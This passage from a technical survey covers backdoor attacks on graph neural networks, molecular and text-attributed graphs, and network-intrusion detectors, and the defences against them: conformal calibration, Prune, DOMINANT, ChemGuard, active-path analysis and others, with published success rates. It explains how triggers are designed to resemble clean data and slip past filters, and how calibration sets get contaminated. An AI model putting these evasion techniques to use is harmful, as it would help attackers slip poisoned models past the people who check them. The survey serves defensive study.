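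Setting a threshold is harder for nodes in one network because neighbours share inputs, so their scores depend on each other. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, prove that calibration remains valid despite this dependence if the graph is fixed, the calibration nodes are a random sample, and the order in which the nodes are listed doesn't affect their scores. If an operator scores every node and then picks the calibration nodes at random, another node picked at random from the same pool is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, however strongly the scores depend on each other. False alarms could still cluster, since neighbouring nodes tend to have correlated errors.

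Investigators rarely choose accounts at random. They may clear one account and then move on to its contacts, a method called snowball sampling. Lunde (2023), in *On the Validity of Conformal Prediction for Network Data Under Non-Uniform Sampling*, shows that conformal methods remain valid for some samples of this kind. For nodes collected by a random walk along the edges, a weighted version is approximately valid in large samples.

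Graphs also grow, and a new node can change the predictions for existing nodes, so calibration scores from last month may no longer be comparable with a score from today. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) recomputes the calibration scores on the current graph whenever it changes. This restores the guarantee if every order of node arrival was equally likely.

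If the network grows by random edges instead, well-connected nodes are more likely to appear early. A node with ten links has ten chances to enter the calibration set, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski give it a tenth of the weight of a node with one link. They tested both remedies on prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. The ranking argument is the same as for alarms. These are the average deviations from 90%, in percentage points:

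| Dataset | New nodes, old scores | New nodes, recomputed | New edges, old scores | New edges, recomputed | New edges, recomputed and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5.86 | 0.28 | 6.86 | 3.88 | 1.93 |
| PubMed | 4.65 | 1.25 | 5.32 | 3.41 | 1.24 |
| Amazon Computers | 6.37 | 0.26 | 7.04 | 5.73 | 2.69 |

A six-point error would be serious for a detector with a 1% target. The old scores tended to make the prediction sets too cautious, but with a backdoor score the error could go in either direction. A customer would have to query the model again for all the calibration nodes after each update.

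Neither remedy deals with real changes in the kind of node that arrives. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) weights each calibration node according to how many steps it is from the new node. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski object that, in a sparse network with few labelled nodes, many new nodes have no calibration nodes close enough to use. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also uses weights and analyses how far the true coverage can fall short of its target when the graph changes over time.

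Even with perfect exchangeability, the false-positive rate can vary between groups. For instance, edge-removal scores depend on how many links a node has. Suppose a detector flags 4% of clean nodes with few links, which make up a fifth of the network, and 0.25% of the other clean nodes. Its overall false-positive rate is 1%, but people with few contacts are 16 times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged for investigation. The operator could set a separate threshold for each group, but each group would need at least 99 clean nodes before the detector could raise an alarm at the 1% level.

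Zargarbashi and Bojchevski add that their guarantee fails if someone chooses which nodes to evaluate after seeing the results. An attacker with access to the service could exploit this by submitting clean but unusual inputs likely to set off the detector, and so exhaust the reviewers.

### Triggers in the calibration set

So far the calibration inputs have all been clean, but an operator may collect them from live traffic after the attack has begun. Suppose 999 calibration inputs include some triggered ones, the target false-positive rate is 1%, and every triggered input scores higher than every clean one. If the calibration inputs were all clean, the detector would catch every triggered input.

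| Triggered inputs among the 999 | Power | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% |
| 20 | 48% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% |

A new triggered input sets off an alarm only if its score is among the ten highest. If the calibration set already contains 20 triggered inputs, those ten scores come from 21 triggered inputs, including the new one, so its chance of setting off an alarm is 10/21. Contamination does little harm while the triggered share of the calibration set stays below the target false-positive rate, so lowering the target to reduce the number of alarms also makes the detector more vulnerable to contamination.

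The false-positive rate stays within its limit when the calibration set is contaminated, so checking for too many alarms would not reveal the contamination, but checking for too few might. A service with a million inputs a day and a 1% false-positive target should expect about 10,000 alarms a day. A much lower number suggests that the calibration set is contaminated or that the traffic has changed.

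Checking the labels of the calibration inputs isn't enough to remove triggers, because a genuine account can still carry a trigger for the class "genuine". Inputs from before the attacker had access to the service are safer but more likely to be out of date. In a shared network, recomputing old scores can bring contamination back, because a trigger attached near a calibration node may change that node's score. Chen and colleagues cite recent work that extends conformal tests to contaminated reference sets, but CASCADE relies on a pure one.

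### Testing detectors on clean models

A detector can have the right false-positive rate on clean inputs and still respond to something other than a backdoor. A large trigger can change even a clean model's predictions, as it did on COLLAB. If a detector flags triggered graphs as often on a clean model as on a backdoored one, it is only detecting unusual graphs.

Kou and colleagues ran this check by showing triggers to a clean agent and to backdoored agents that had learned a different trigger. Where the agent ignored the trigger, IDEA raised alarms on 0.8% to 1.2% of steps in all cases but one, which had alarms on 3.7%. One agent often obeyed a trigger from another attack because that trigger contained the icon from the agent's own, and IDEA flagged 89.6% of those steps. IDEA therefore mostly raised alarms when a backdoor was activated.

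Clean models matter even more in model-level detection, where each model is one test case. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines the weight changes from fine-tuning. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. The paper's original false-positive rate came from models trained with a single recipe, so it didn't cover changes in learning rate. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six. This is still weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because a detector with a true rate of 39% would flag none of six clean models about 5% of the time.

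A backdoor detector for GNNs needs testing on clean models with different architectures and training settings. The customer should recompute the calibration scores whenever the supplier updates the model, because the old scores came from the previous version.

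## Anomaly scores and triggers that resemble clean data

A customer can check a submitted graph for unusual nodes without querying the model or knowing how it was trained. These anomaly filters stop some of the best-known graph backdoors almost completely, but they fail when the trigger resembles clean data.

### Unusual inputs and influential ones

How unusual an input is doesn't determine whether part of it controls the prediction. A genuine Twitter account that follows 5,000 weather stations is very unusual, but if the model labels it "genuine" with or without those links, the links don't control the prediction. Zhang and Dai, who introduced the DPGBA attack, note that standard datasets contain outliers before anyone tampers with them.

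Triggers with ordinary features can also control a prediction. DPGBA's trigger nodes have features much like those of clean nodes, yet attaching them to test nodes makes the model assign more than 90% of those test nodes to the target class.

The two properties tend to occur together in simpler attacks. Zhang and Dai argue that a model learns to associate an outlier with the target class more easily than it learns an ordinary pattern. An attack that optimises only for success therefore tends to produce outliers, as GTA does. They also tested triggers made from random subgraphs, with features sampled from clean nodes or from a distribution fitted to them. An outlier filter barely affected these triggers, but their success rate was only 35% to 45% on Cora and 0% on Flickr.

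### Prune

Dai and colleagues proposed a filter called Prune alongside their own attack, UGBA. It relies on the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other, and cuts edges between nodes with low cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert}$$

Here $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the features of the two nodes. In Cora, each paper's features are a list of ones and zeros that record which words from a fixed dictionary it contains. If two papers contain 20 of these words each, their similarity is 10/20 = 0.5 when they share 10 words and 2/20 = 0.1 when they share two.

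Prune needs node features, edges and a threshold, but no labels, model or clean examples. Zhang and Dai set the threshold to remove about 10% of edges, so a graph with 5,000 edges would lose about 500 whether or not any of them led to a trigger. Most would be genuine links between dissimilar nodes, such as a biology paper's citation of a statistics textbook. False alarms should be especially common in heterophilic graphs, where links between different classes are normal.

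### Outlier detection with DOMINANT

Like CoGBD, DOMINANT flags the nodes that a network reconstructs worst. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input before trying to reconstruct it. The anomaly score combines the errors for a node's features and its links:

$$e_i = a\,\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert + (1-a)\,\lVert A_i - \hat{A}_i\rVert$$

In this formula, $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$, and $A_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which other nodes node $i$ links to. The hats mark the reconstructions, and $a$ sets the balance between the two errors.

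Zhang and Dai train DOMINANT, an autoencoder, on the poisoned graph, remove the 3% of nodes with the highest anomaly scores, and train the classifier on the rest. They then use the same autoencoder and threshold to remove high-scoring test nodes, which is a form of input-level detection. A customer without the training graph could do this second step by training the autoencoder on their own clean nodes and setting the threshold with a calibration set.

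As with CoGBD, a fixed 3% cutoff flags many clean nodes. On OGB-arxiv, at least 2,400 of the roughly 4,100 removed nodes are clean, even if the filter removes every trigger node. This hardly affects the classifier's accuracy on a graph without triggers, which is 65.8% with the filter and 65.9% without it. The false positives would matter much more to an operator who had to investigate every removed node.

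The cutoff also limits how many triggers the filter can remove, to about 66 on Cora. Zhang and Dai's attack adds at most 30 trigger nodes there, well within the limit. With more triggers than the limit, the threshold would lie among the triggers' own scores, and test triggers with scores below it would pass.

### Results against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA

When Zhang and colleagues introduced RIGBD, they compared it with both filters. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

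| Attack | Cora, no defence | Cora, Prune | Cora, outlier detection | OGB-arxiv, no defence | OGB-arxiv, Prune | OGB-arxiv, outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 98.98 | 17.63 | 0.04 | 75.34 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| UGBA | 98.76 | 98.89 | 0.03 | 98.82 | 93.07 | 0.01 |
| DPGBA | 97.72 | 91.82 | 94.33 | 95.63 | 90.47 | 93.30 |

The other four datasets showed the same pattern. Outlier detection kept GTA and UGBA at or below 2.12% on all of them, while DPGBA stayed at or above 88% under either filter.

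The reported attack success rates on PubMed under outlier detection, 0.03% for GTA and 0.01% for UGBA, are lower than the model's ordinary errors would produce. PubMed has three classes, and the model's accuracy there is about 85%. If its errors were evenly spread, the model would assign the target label to about 7% of nodes from other classes even without a trigger. The evaluation probably counts an attack as a failure whenever the filter removes the trigger, whatever the model then predicts.

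GTA's trigger nodes have features unlike those of the nodes they attach to, so Prune cuts many of the connecting edges. The trigger nodes are also far from the clean data as a whole, so outlier detection can identify them.

UGBA's triggers have high cosine similarity to their target nodes, so Prune doesn't remove them. But cosine similarity compares only the direction of two feature vectors, and the triggers' features have unusually large values. Suppose a node has the features (1, 2) and a trigger node has (10, 20). Their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, even though the trigger's values are ten times as large. If a GCN averages the trigger with three nodes that all have the features (1, 2), the trigger contributes 77% of the total. These large values also make UGBA's triggers hard to reconstruct, so outlier detection finds them.

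DPGBA's triggers lack this weakness, because their reconstruction errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv are close to the average for clean nodes. A threshold low enough to catch a typical trigger might therefore remove half the clean nodes as well. The conformal p-value for such an error would be around 0.5. Zhang and Dai also tried five other graph outlier detectors on four datasets, and the attack success rate was at least 90.9% in every case.

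Prune can still catch a trigger that resembles the clean data as a whole. For example, a trigger node that looks exactly like an ordinary biology paper could stand out when attached to a paper on databases. When Zhang and Dai tested DPGBA against Prune, they also required each trigger to resemble its target node. The success rates of about 90% under Prune may depend on this requirement.

### How stable the results are

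Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, repeated the comparison on graphs where every node carries a text, such as a paper's abstract. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, which replaces the usual word lists as the node's features. The success rates, in per cent, were often very different:

| Attack | Cora, Prune | Cora, outlier detection | PubMed, Prune | PubMed, outlier detection |
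|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.25 | 46.12 | 26.31 | 87.34 |
| UGBA | 93.33 | 0.00 | 91.84 | 30.25 |
| DPGBA | 19.47 | 93.94 | 89.59 | 18.84 |

On PubMed, outlier detection stopped most DPGBA attacks and few GTA attacks, the opposite of the earlier result. Prune reduced DPGBA's success rate to 19.47% on Cora and 0.00% on OGB-arxiv, as one would expect if the triggers did not have to resemble their target nodes.

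The change of features may explain part of the difference, since a trigger that is rare in one set of features can be ordinary in another. The implementations may also differ. Either way, an operator cannot assume that a filter's published results will hold for their own data.

### When a clean model follows the trigger

Zhang and colleagues also removed DPGBA's triggers from the training data, trained a new model on the clean graph, and attached triggers to test nodes. The new model had no backdoor, but it still assigned 34.72% of triggered nodes to the target class on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv.

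They compare these rates with chance, which is 14.29% for Cora's seven classes and 2.5% for the 40 classes of OGB-arxiv. Chance is too high a baseline because a trained model mislabels fewer nodes than random guessing would. If a model with 83% accuracy on Cora spread its errors evenly, only about 3% of nodes from other classes would receive the target label without a trigger. The trigger's effect on the clean model is therefore probably much larger than the comparison with 14.29% suggests.

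Zhang and colleagues explain that a trigger can imitate the usual neighbours of nodes in the target class. For example, most papers that cite work on case-based reasoning are about case-based reasoning, so a good classifier should treat such citations as evidence of that topic. An attacker can supply the same kind of evidence by linking several fake papers on case-based reasoning to a paper on rule learning. Cleaning the training data cannot remove the model's response to this evidence, because the model learned that response from clean examples.

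Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on how much it adds to the trigger's effect on a clean model. On Cora, the backdoored model assigns 97.72% of triggered nodes to the target class. For at least 63% of triggered nodes, it predicts the target class and the clean model does not. On OGB-arxiv, the share is at least 90%. A customer with an independent clean model could look for these disagreements, although two clean models would also disagree about some clean nodes. Another sign is the backdoored model's unusually strong dependence on the trigger, which RIGBD uses to find most nodes poisoned by DPGBA.

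The remaining nodes are harder to judge. If the trigger works on both models, comparing their predictions won't expose it. Removing the trigger's edges might change the prediction sharply, but so might removing the most informative citations from an unaltered paper. The node's own text may still be about rule learning while its new neighbours are about case-based reasoning, but genuine papers also cite work from other fields.

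An operator would then need evidence beyond the graph's features and structure. The fake papers might all have come from one newly registered account, or an expert might read the paper and reject the predicted label. Such evidence could show that someone manipulated the input, but not that the model has a backdoor, because a clean model would have made the same mistake.

### Rules from chemistry

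Domain knowledge can show that some triggers are impossible, which is stronger evidence than rarity. A carbon atom in an ordinary organic molecule forms four bonds, so a graph whose trigger adds a fifth does not represent a real compound. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* that most tests of molecular backdoors ignore such rules, while real chemistry software enforces them before the data reaches a model.

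The ChemGuard check makes the usual rules explicit. Chemists often store a molecule as a string of text, such as CCO for ethanol. ChemGuard accepts a submission if standard software can turn the string into a valid molecule with the same atoms and bonds as the submitted graph. It needs no access to the model.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the check to training molecules and again to triggered test molecules, counting any rejected test molecule as a failed attack. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the older attacks a tool that tries to turn each change into a valid one. The four datasets label molecules by whether they enter the brain (BBBP), inhibit a particular enzyme (BACE), cause side effects (SIDER) or are toxic (Tox21). The table gives attack success, in per cent, without and then with ChemGuard:

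| Attack | BBBP | BACE | SIDER | Tox21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 73.2 → 54.5 | 48.0 → 27.5 | 66.5 → 50.0 | 42.8 → 16.7 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 72.2 → 46.3 | 82.7 → 13.4 | 83.3 → 51.2 | 96.4 → 24.6 |
| UGBA | 60.7 → 47.8 | 67.2 → 15.4 | 86.2 → 53.1 | 97.1 → 22.8 |
| DPGBA | 69.2 → 52.9 | 55.7 → 16.5 | 49.7 → 45.3 | 52.8 → 18.5 |
| ChemBack | 69.4 → 69.4 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 81.8 → 81.8 |

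ChemGuard weakened all four older attacks on every dataset. It helped most on BACE, where it reduced the attacks' success rates to no more than 28%, the clean model's overall error rate. DPGBA's triggers can pass outlier detection, but most failed ChemGuard's check because a molecule with typical features can still be chemically impossible.

However, some of the figures are hard to reconcile. On BBBP, ChemGuard accepted 8% of GTA's poisoned training molecules, but the attack still succeeded on 54% of triggered test molecules. Because a rejected molecule counts as a failed attack, at least 54% of the triggered test molecules must have passed the same check. The 8% figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across five runs.

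ChemBack is Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, and its triggers produce valid molecules that resemble those of the target class. ChemGuard accepted all of them, so it had no effect on attack success. The attack reduced clean accuracy on BBBP from 86.3% to 81.1%, which a careful owner might notice, but by at most 2.5 points on the other datasets.

The resemblance to the target class protects ChemBack from a different defence. Spectral Signatures, a method from image classification, removes training examples whose internal representations stand out from the rest. On SIDER, ChemBack's success rate under this defence was 98.5%. When Nguyen and colleagues dropped the resemblance but kept the triggers valid, it fell to 39.3%. Defences that look for other signs did little better against the full attack on SIDER, where it succeeded 96.4% of the time under DShield and 92.7% under RIGBD. (The RIGBD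 result comes from graph classification, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed the method for nodes.)

Nguyen and colleagues describe ChemGuard as a first check on what enters the system, not as a trigger detector. It doesn't assess whether anyone could make the molecule, whether it would be a sensible drug candidate, or whether an expert would find it odd. Stricter rules might stop more triggers, but they would probably also reject more genuine molecules, especially new ones.

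### Text-attributed graphs and foundation models

Recent attacks extend ordinary-looking triggers to other kinds of graph. Luo and colleagues' attack, TAGBD, changes only a node's text and leaves every edge in place. One version replaces the text and the other adds to it.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trojaning the Alignment*, attack graph foundation models, which learn to match parts of a graph with descriptions in words so that one model can serve many tasks. The trigger nodes in their attack, STAG, carry readable text and barely change the typical number of links per node around the target. The results for STAG are averages over three models. All figures are attack success rates in per cent:

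| Attack | Dataset | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGBD, text replaced | Cora | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| TAGBD, text added | Cora | 99.63 | 99.37 | 95.20 |
| TAGBD, text replaced | OGB-arxiv | 99.52 | 99.96 | 99.73 |
| TAGBD, text added | OGB-arxiv | 96.47 | 97.70 | 81.61 |
| STAG | Cora | 96.97 | 95.20 | 96.63 |
| STAG | OGB-arxiv | 97.40 | 96.60 | 97.33 |

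Lin and colleagues also used DOMINANT to remove the 3% of edges with the largest reconstruction errors, and STAG still succeeded about 97% of the time on both datasets.

Prune is weak against TAGBD because cutting a node's edges doesn't remove a trigger in the node's own text. Checking the text itself may be more useful. Luo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, and found that replacement texts were less natural than the originals. Perplexity stayed closer to normal when the attack added text instead, so a fluency check would probably work better against the version that replaces the text.

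In the TAGBD results on Cora, the model trained without an attack has an accuracy of 77.8%, while the backdoored model reaches 86.7% on clean nodes. Poisoning the data should not make a model nine points more accurate, so the two figures may come from different conditions. The discrepancy doesn't explain the high attack success, but it is a reason to want an independent test.

STAG assumes a much more powerful attacker, who supplies some of the training data and also the software that turns text into numbers, so a defender cannot fully trust similarities computed with that software. The poisoning rate is 0.4 and each trigger has eight nodes. If the rate applies to all training nodes, the graph contains about three trigger nodes for every original training node. An autoencoder trained on such a graph could learn the triggers as the normal pattern, and a filter that removes 3% of nodes would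 leave most of them in place. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how these filters would perform against rare triggers.

### Graphs with several kinds of node

A heterogeneous graph contains more than one type of node, such as authors, papers and conferences. *HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks models for these graphs with triggers whose features and links vary from one target to the next. On ACM, a network of research papers, the attack succeeded between 97.0% and 99.8% of the time with two common types of model. The group also reports that the attack remains effective against its own defence, which clusters nodes by structure.

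HeteroHBA minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its trigger features and clean ones. An MMD test on node features would therefore rarely detect the triggers if it used a similar kernel and the attacker had made the discrepancy small enough. The same test on the model's predictions could still detect that the model predicts the target class more often, since the trigger has to change predictions to succeed.

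## Triggers in network traffic graphs

To place a trigger in a network traffic graph, an attacker has to send it as packets through equipment that the defender controls, whereas a trigger in a social network or a molecule only has to exist as data. This requirement rules out many triggers, but ordinary-looking traffic is easy to produce and hard to filter.

### From flows to a graph

Many network intrusion detection systems look for malicious communication in flow records. Each record summarises one exchange between two endpoints, including its duration and its packet and byte counts. A GNN-based detector joins the records into a graph and labels each flow as benign or malicious. In a flow graph, endpoints are nodes and flows are edges, so the task is edge classification. In a line graph, flows are nodes, and an edge joins any two flows that share an endpoint, so the task is node classification.

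Suppose an infected machine C probes machines P, Q and R with two packets each, while an ordinary user U exchanges 50 packets with P. A simple detector could assign each machine the average packet count of its flows, and describe each flow by the values of the two machines it connects. C then sends one ordinary 50-packet flow to a server S.

| Flow | Packets | Values of its two ends | Values after C contacts S |
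|---|---|---|---|
| C to P | 2 | 2 and 26 | 14 and 26 |
| C to Q | 2 | 2 and 2 | 14 and 2 |
| C to R | 2 | 2 and 2 | 14 and 2 |
| U to P | 50 | 50 and 26 | 50 and 26 |

The probes are unchanged, but the extra flow has moved C's value a quarter of the way towards an ordinary user's. In the line graph, the extra flow would be a new node linked to all three probes.

Real detectors use dozens of features and learned weights. E-GraphSAGE, a widely used flow-graph detector, also treats every combination of IP address and port number as a separate node, so one machine can appear as many nodes.

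The detector can only build the graph after collecting some flows, and how long it waits affects what it can find. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood one victim. Each flow may look normal, and the many senders around one victim give the attack away. Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks in Network Intrusion Detection*, tested E-GraphSAGE on graphs covering different lengths of time. These are some of the F1 scores:

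| Malicious traffic | Whole test set | 1 second | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0.985 | 0.671 | 0.808 | 0.979 |
| DDoS | 0.942 | 0.683 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| Network scan | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.986 | 0.869 |
| DoS (denial of service) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The one-second DDoS graphs contained about one malicious and one benign flow on average, so they had almost no structure to learn from. The DoS detector did equally well on graphs that small, which suggests that it relies on the features of each flow and hardly uses the graph.

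### What an attacker can change

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) describes what an attacker can do if they have taken over some machines but have no access to the detector. The attacker can make a malicious flow longer or larger with delays and padding, and can start new flows from the machines they control to other machines on the network or to new endpoints. The attacker cannot remove a flow from the graph without breaking into the software that records the traffic or builds the graph. Sending traffic that appears to come from a machine they don't control requires a forged address, which common network filters block.

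Within these limits, an attacker can easily add flows. A single packet is enough to create a flow record, and the malicious flows still work because the attacker hasn't altered them. The defender can't ignore new endpoints, because intrusions often come from outside the network and nobody knows in advance every port that legitimate programs will use.

Because the attacker can't remove traffic, all the evidence of the original attack is still in the graph, which helps the defender. If C adds a flow to disguise its probes, deleting that flow restores the original graph. Timing also helps the defender, because an added flow affects the prediction only if the detector puts it in the same graph as the malicious one. An attacker who doesn't know when each graph begins may have to keep sending the added flow.

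Checking traffic against the rules of network protocols is less helpful. It can reject invalid traffic, and *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) shows that carelessly inserted packets cause warnings in Wireshark, a common traffic analyser, for errors such as acknowledging data that nobody sent. But a trigger made of valid exchanges will pass. ChemGuard's check for impossible molecules has the same weakness.

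### Evading a clean detector

Venturi and colleagues tested attacks that only add flows at test time, to try to make a normally trained GNN misclassify the malicious flows. These are not backdoor attacks, because the attacker never alters the training data. The tests used CTU-13, which contains botnet traffic, and ToN-IoT, which covers attacks on connected devices.

Changing the features of malicious flows had little effect on the GNNs, although on CTU-13 it reduced the detection rate of a random forest, a standard non-graph classifier, to about 10%. Adding flows reduced detection by the GNNs much more. One ordinary flow from each compromised node to a random destination caused E-GraphSAGE to miss most of the botnet traffic. A line-graph detector was more robust, but in most cases its detection rate fell below 50% with more than five added flows per node.

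Adding one flow per node can add a lot of traffic, because each address and port pair is a node. It added between 201 and 13,755 flows, depending on the test set. For the Menti botnet, 201 compromised nodes sent 204 malicious flows, so the added flows nearly doubled the number from those nodes, and about half of the total were then benign.

The same attack had no visible effect on the DoS detector. Venturi and colleagues suggest this was because the DoS test had only 202 compromised nodes, but the Menti test had about as many. One difference is that the DoS nodes sent about 23 malicious flows each, so a few benign flows changed the mixture less. Another is that the DoS detector may work without the graph, as the one-second test suggests.

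Adding new endpoints seemed less effective. E-GraphSAGE's detection rate dropped clearly only with about 100 new nodes and five flows to each. However, a single new node added at most 20 flows in total, so the comparison with one flow per compromised node is uneven. Extra malicious flows also lowered detection, but large numbers of them sometimes raised it again, probably because they formed a pattern the detector recognised.

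In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025 conference paper, preprint August 2026) propose a defence against these attacks. The defender first trains E-GraphSAGE as usual, then continues training while adding copies of benign flows between nodes that have few connections, so that the model learns to recognise malicious flows among unfamiliar benign ones. The defence requires the training data, its labels and control of the training process.

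The improvement was largest for Menti. Averaged over tests with between one and 20 benign flows added per node, the detection rate rose from 2.7% with the ordinary detector to 92.6% with the hardened one. The 2.7% average implies that a single added flow per node cut the ordinary detector's rate from 100% to at most 14%. None of the hardened detectors caught everything under attack. On traffic without added flows, hardening barely changed the average F1 score, which went from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT.

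This defence probably wouldn't remove a backdoor. If the training data already contained flows containing the trigger and labelled "benign", the extra training would include them too, and could reinforce the association between the trigger and that label.

Evasion and backdoors can look identical in a model's predictions, since in both cases a few added flows make a malicious flow pass as benign. Comparing the predictions with those of a clean model would help to distinguish them, as with DPGBA's triggers. None of the studies discussed here involves a backdoor planted in a GNN for network traffic. The evidence on backdoors in this field comes from classifiers that use flow statistics without a graph.

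### Backdoors in flow classifiers

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can add traffic to the training data but can't change its labels. The data included the Neris botnet from CTU-13, a second botnet dataset, and recordings of chat, video and file transfers. Most of the classifiers used totals over 30-second windows, such as bytes sent or connections made.

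On Neris, the attack success rate against a decision-tree classifier reached 0.7 with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, and 0.95 with 1%. The F1 score on clean traffic fell by less than 0.04 on average. A neural network was generally harder to attack, though the best triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

These rates count only test items that a clean model classified correctly without the trigger, so ordinary errors don't inflate them. They could still include some evasion, because extra traffic can fool a clean flow classifier, as it did with the random forest. A further experiment gives better evidence of a real backdoor, because the trigger rarely worked until the model had seen enough poisoned examples. When the classifier used features learned by an autoencoder, the success rate rose from 1.3% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 63.4% with 10% poisoned.

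Severi and colleagues then tested whether the poisoned training data could be detected as outliers. They trained an Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, on clean traffic and used it to look for poisoned items at a 1% poisoning rate. Its F1 scores were between 0.012 and 0.019. If 1% of the items it examined were poisoned, flagging every item would have scored about 0.020. The area under its precision-recall curve was between 0.045 and 0.099, compared with about 0.01 for random guessing. Its ranking of the items therefore contained some information about which were poisoned, but far too little to be useful.

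The other check used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. The poisoned and clean training sets were closer together than ordinary training and test traffic, which had a distance of 0.24. This is weak evidence that the triggers were inconspicuous, because two datasets that differ in only 1% of their records can't be more than about 0.07 apart, however strange those records are. Both checks also concern training data, so they don't measure how well a defender could spot a triggered flow in live traffic.

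Chathoth and Lee's attack, PCAP-Backdoor, also keeps the labels correct. The attacker contributes only benign traffic to the training data, in most tests from a single device. The data came from a simulated industrial pump and from nine connected household and office devices, and the classifiers were neural networks. The paper's headline claim is that poisoning 1% or less of the training data is enough, but its main results use 2%:

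| Malicious traffic | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Pump: Modbus flooding | 0.98 |
| Pump: ICMP flooding | 0.97 |
| Pump: TCP SYN flooding | 0.82 |
| Pump: man in the middle | 0.78 |
| Devices: wiretapping | 0.95 |
| Devices: fuzzing | 0.92 |
| Devices: Mirai botnet | 0.39 |

Chathoth and Lee attribute the poor result on Mirai to the small amount of traffic from each device. Spacing the trigger's packets more closely improved the result.

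Chathoth and Lee tested activation clustering, a defence that requires access to the model's internals. It groups the inputs that the model classified as benign by their activity in the last hidden layer. If the model has a backdoor, truly benign traffic and triggered attacks should form two separate groups, but here the triggered attacks were spread across both. A measure of how well the groups separate was 0.62 for two groups and 0.73 for three, which Chathoth and Lee take as further evidence that the method failed. The spread of triggered attacks across both groups is stronger evidence, since benign traffic from different devices could form several groups without any attack.

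### Following active paths

Looking only at the last layer discards information about which input features led to the prediction. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (March 2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues trace the prediction back to those features.

The method works on networks whose hidden units use the ReLU function, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, the units at zero play no part in the prediction. The connections that remain, from the input features to the output, are the active paths. Along them the network is just a weighted sum, apart from constant terms, so feature $j$ of input $i$ contributes

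$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is its total weight along the active paths.

For example, a network could have two features, two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0,\,2x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1)$, and the output $3h_1 + h_2$. For the input (2, 1), $h_1$ is 3 and $h_2$ is 0. Only the paths through $h_1$ are active, so the output is $6x_1 - 3x_2 = 12 - 3 = 9$. The first feature contributes 12 and the second −3.

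The defender calculates these contributions for every flow the model labels benign and clusters the flows by their contributions. A trigger should make the same feature dominate every prediction it affects, so triggered flows should form a separate cluster. An analyst then looks at the features whose contributions differ most from those in the largest cluster and judges whether the difference has an innocent explanation.

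Høyheim and colleagues tested this on flow records from simulated attacks on a small company. They put a trigger in 1% of the records and relabeled the malicious ones among them as "benign". The trigger was an unusual value in one or two features. With a one-feature trigger, all 3,233 flows in the suspicious cluster had the trigger value, and only three flows with that value ended up in the main cluster.

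To remove the backdoor, they set to zero the weights that connected the trigger features to the first hidden layer along the paths that triggered flows commonly used. This needs no retraining. The table shows how often the model recognised malicious flows:

| Trigger | Without trigger, before | With trigger, before | Without trigger, after | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
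| Two features | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

All of these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 231, so the test probably contained only 231 malicious flows. That is enough to show that the removal worked, but not to measure a small loss of accuracy.

The defender needs the model's weights and data in which the trigger already appears often enough to form a cluster, but doesn't need a separate clean dataset. The trigger in these tests was easy to detect because its values never occurred in the original traffic, so a simple range check would have found them. Høyheim and colleagues caution that they used one synthetic dataset, and that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from a feature the model has learned to rely on too heavily.

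The method would be harder to apply to a GNN. The calculation would still be possible, because for a fixed graph, a GNN with ReLU units also computes a weighted sum along its active paths. But each flow has different neighbours, and a trigger made of added flows has no fixed place among the inputs, so the defender would have to combine contributions across neighbours before comparing flows.

### One triggered flow under three tests

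Suppose an organisation uses a GNN detector with a backdoor. An infected machine sends a malicious flow and one ordinary-looking flow that serves as the trigger, and the detector labels both benign. Here we reason about what each kind of test would reveal, but we have not measured it.

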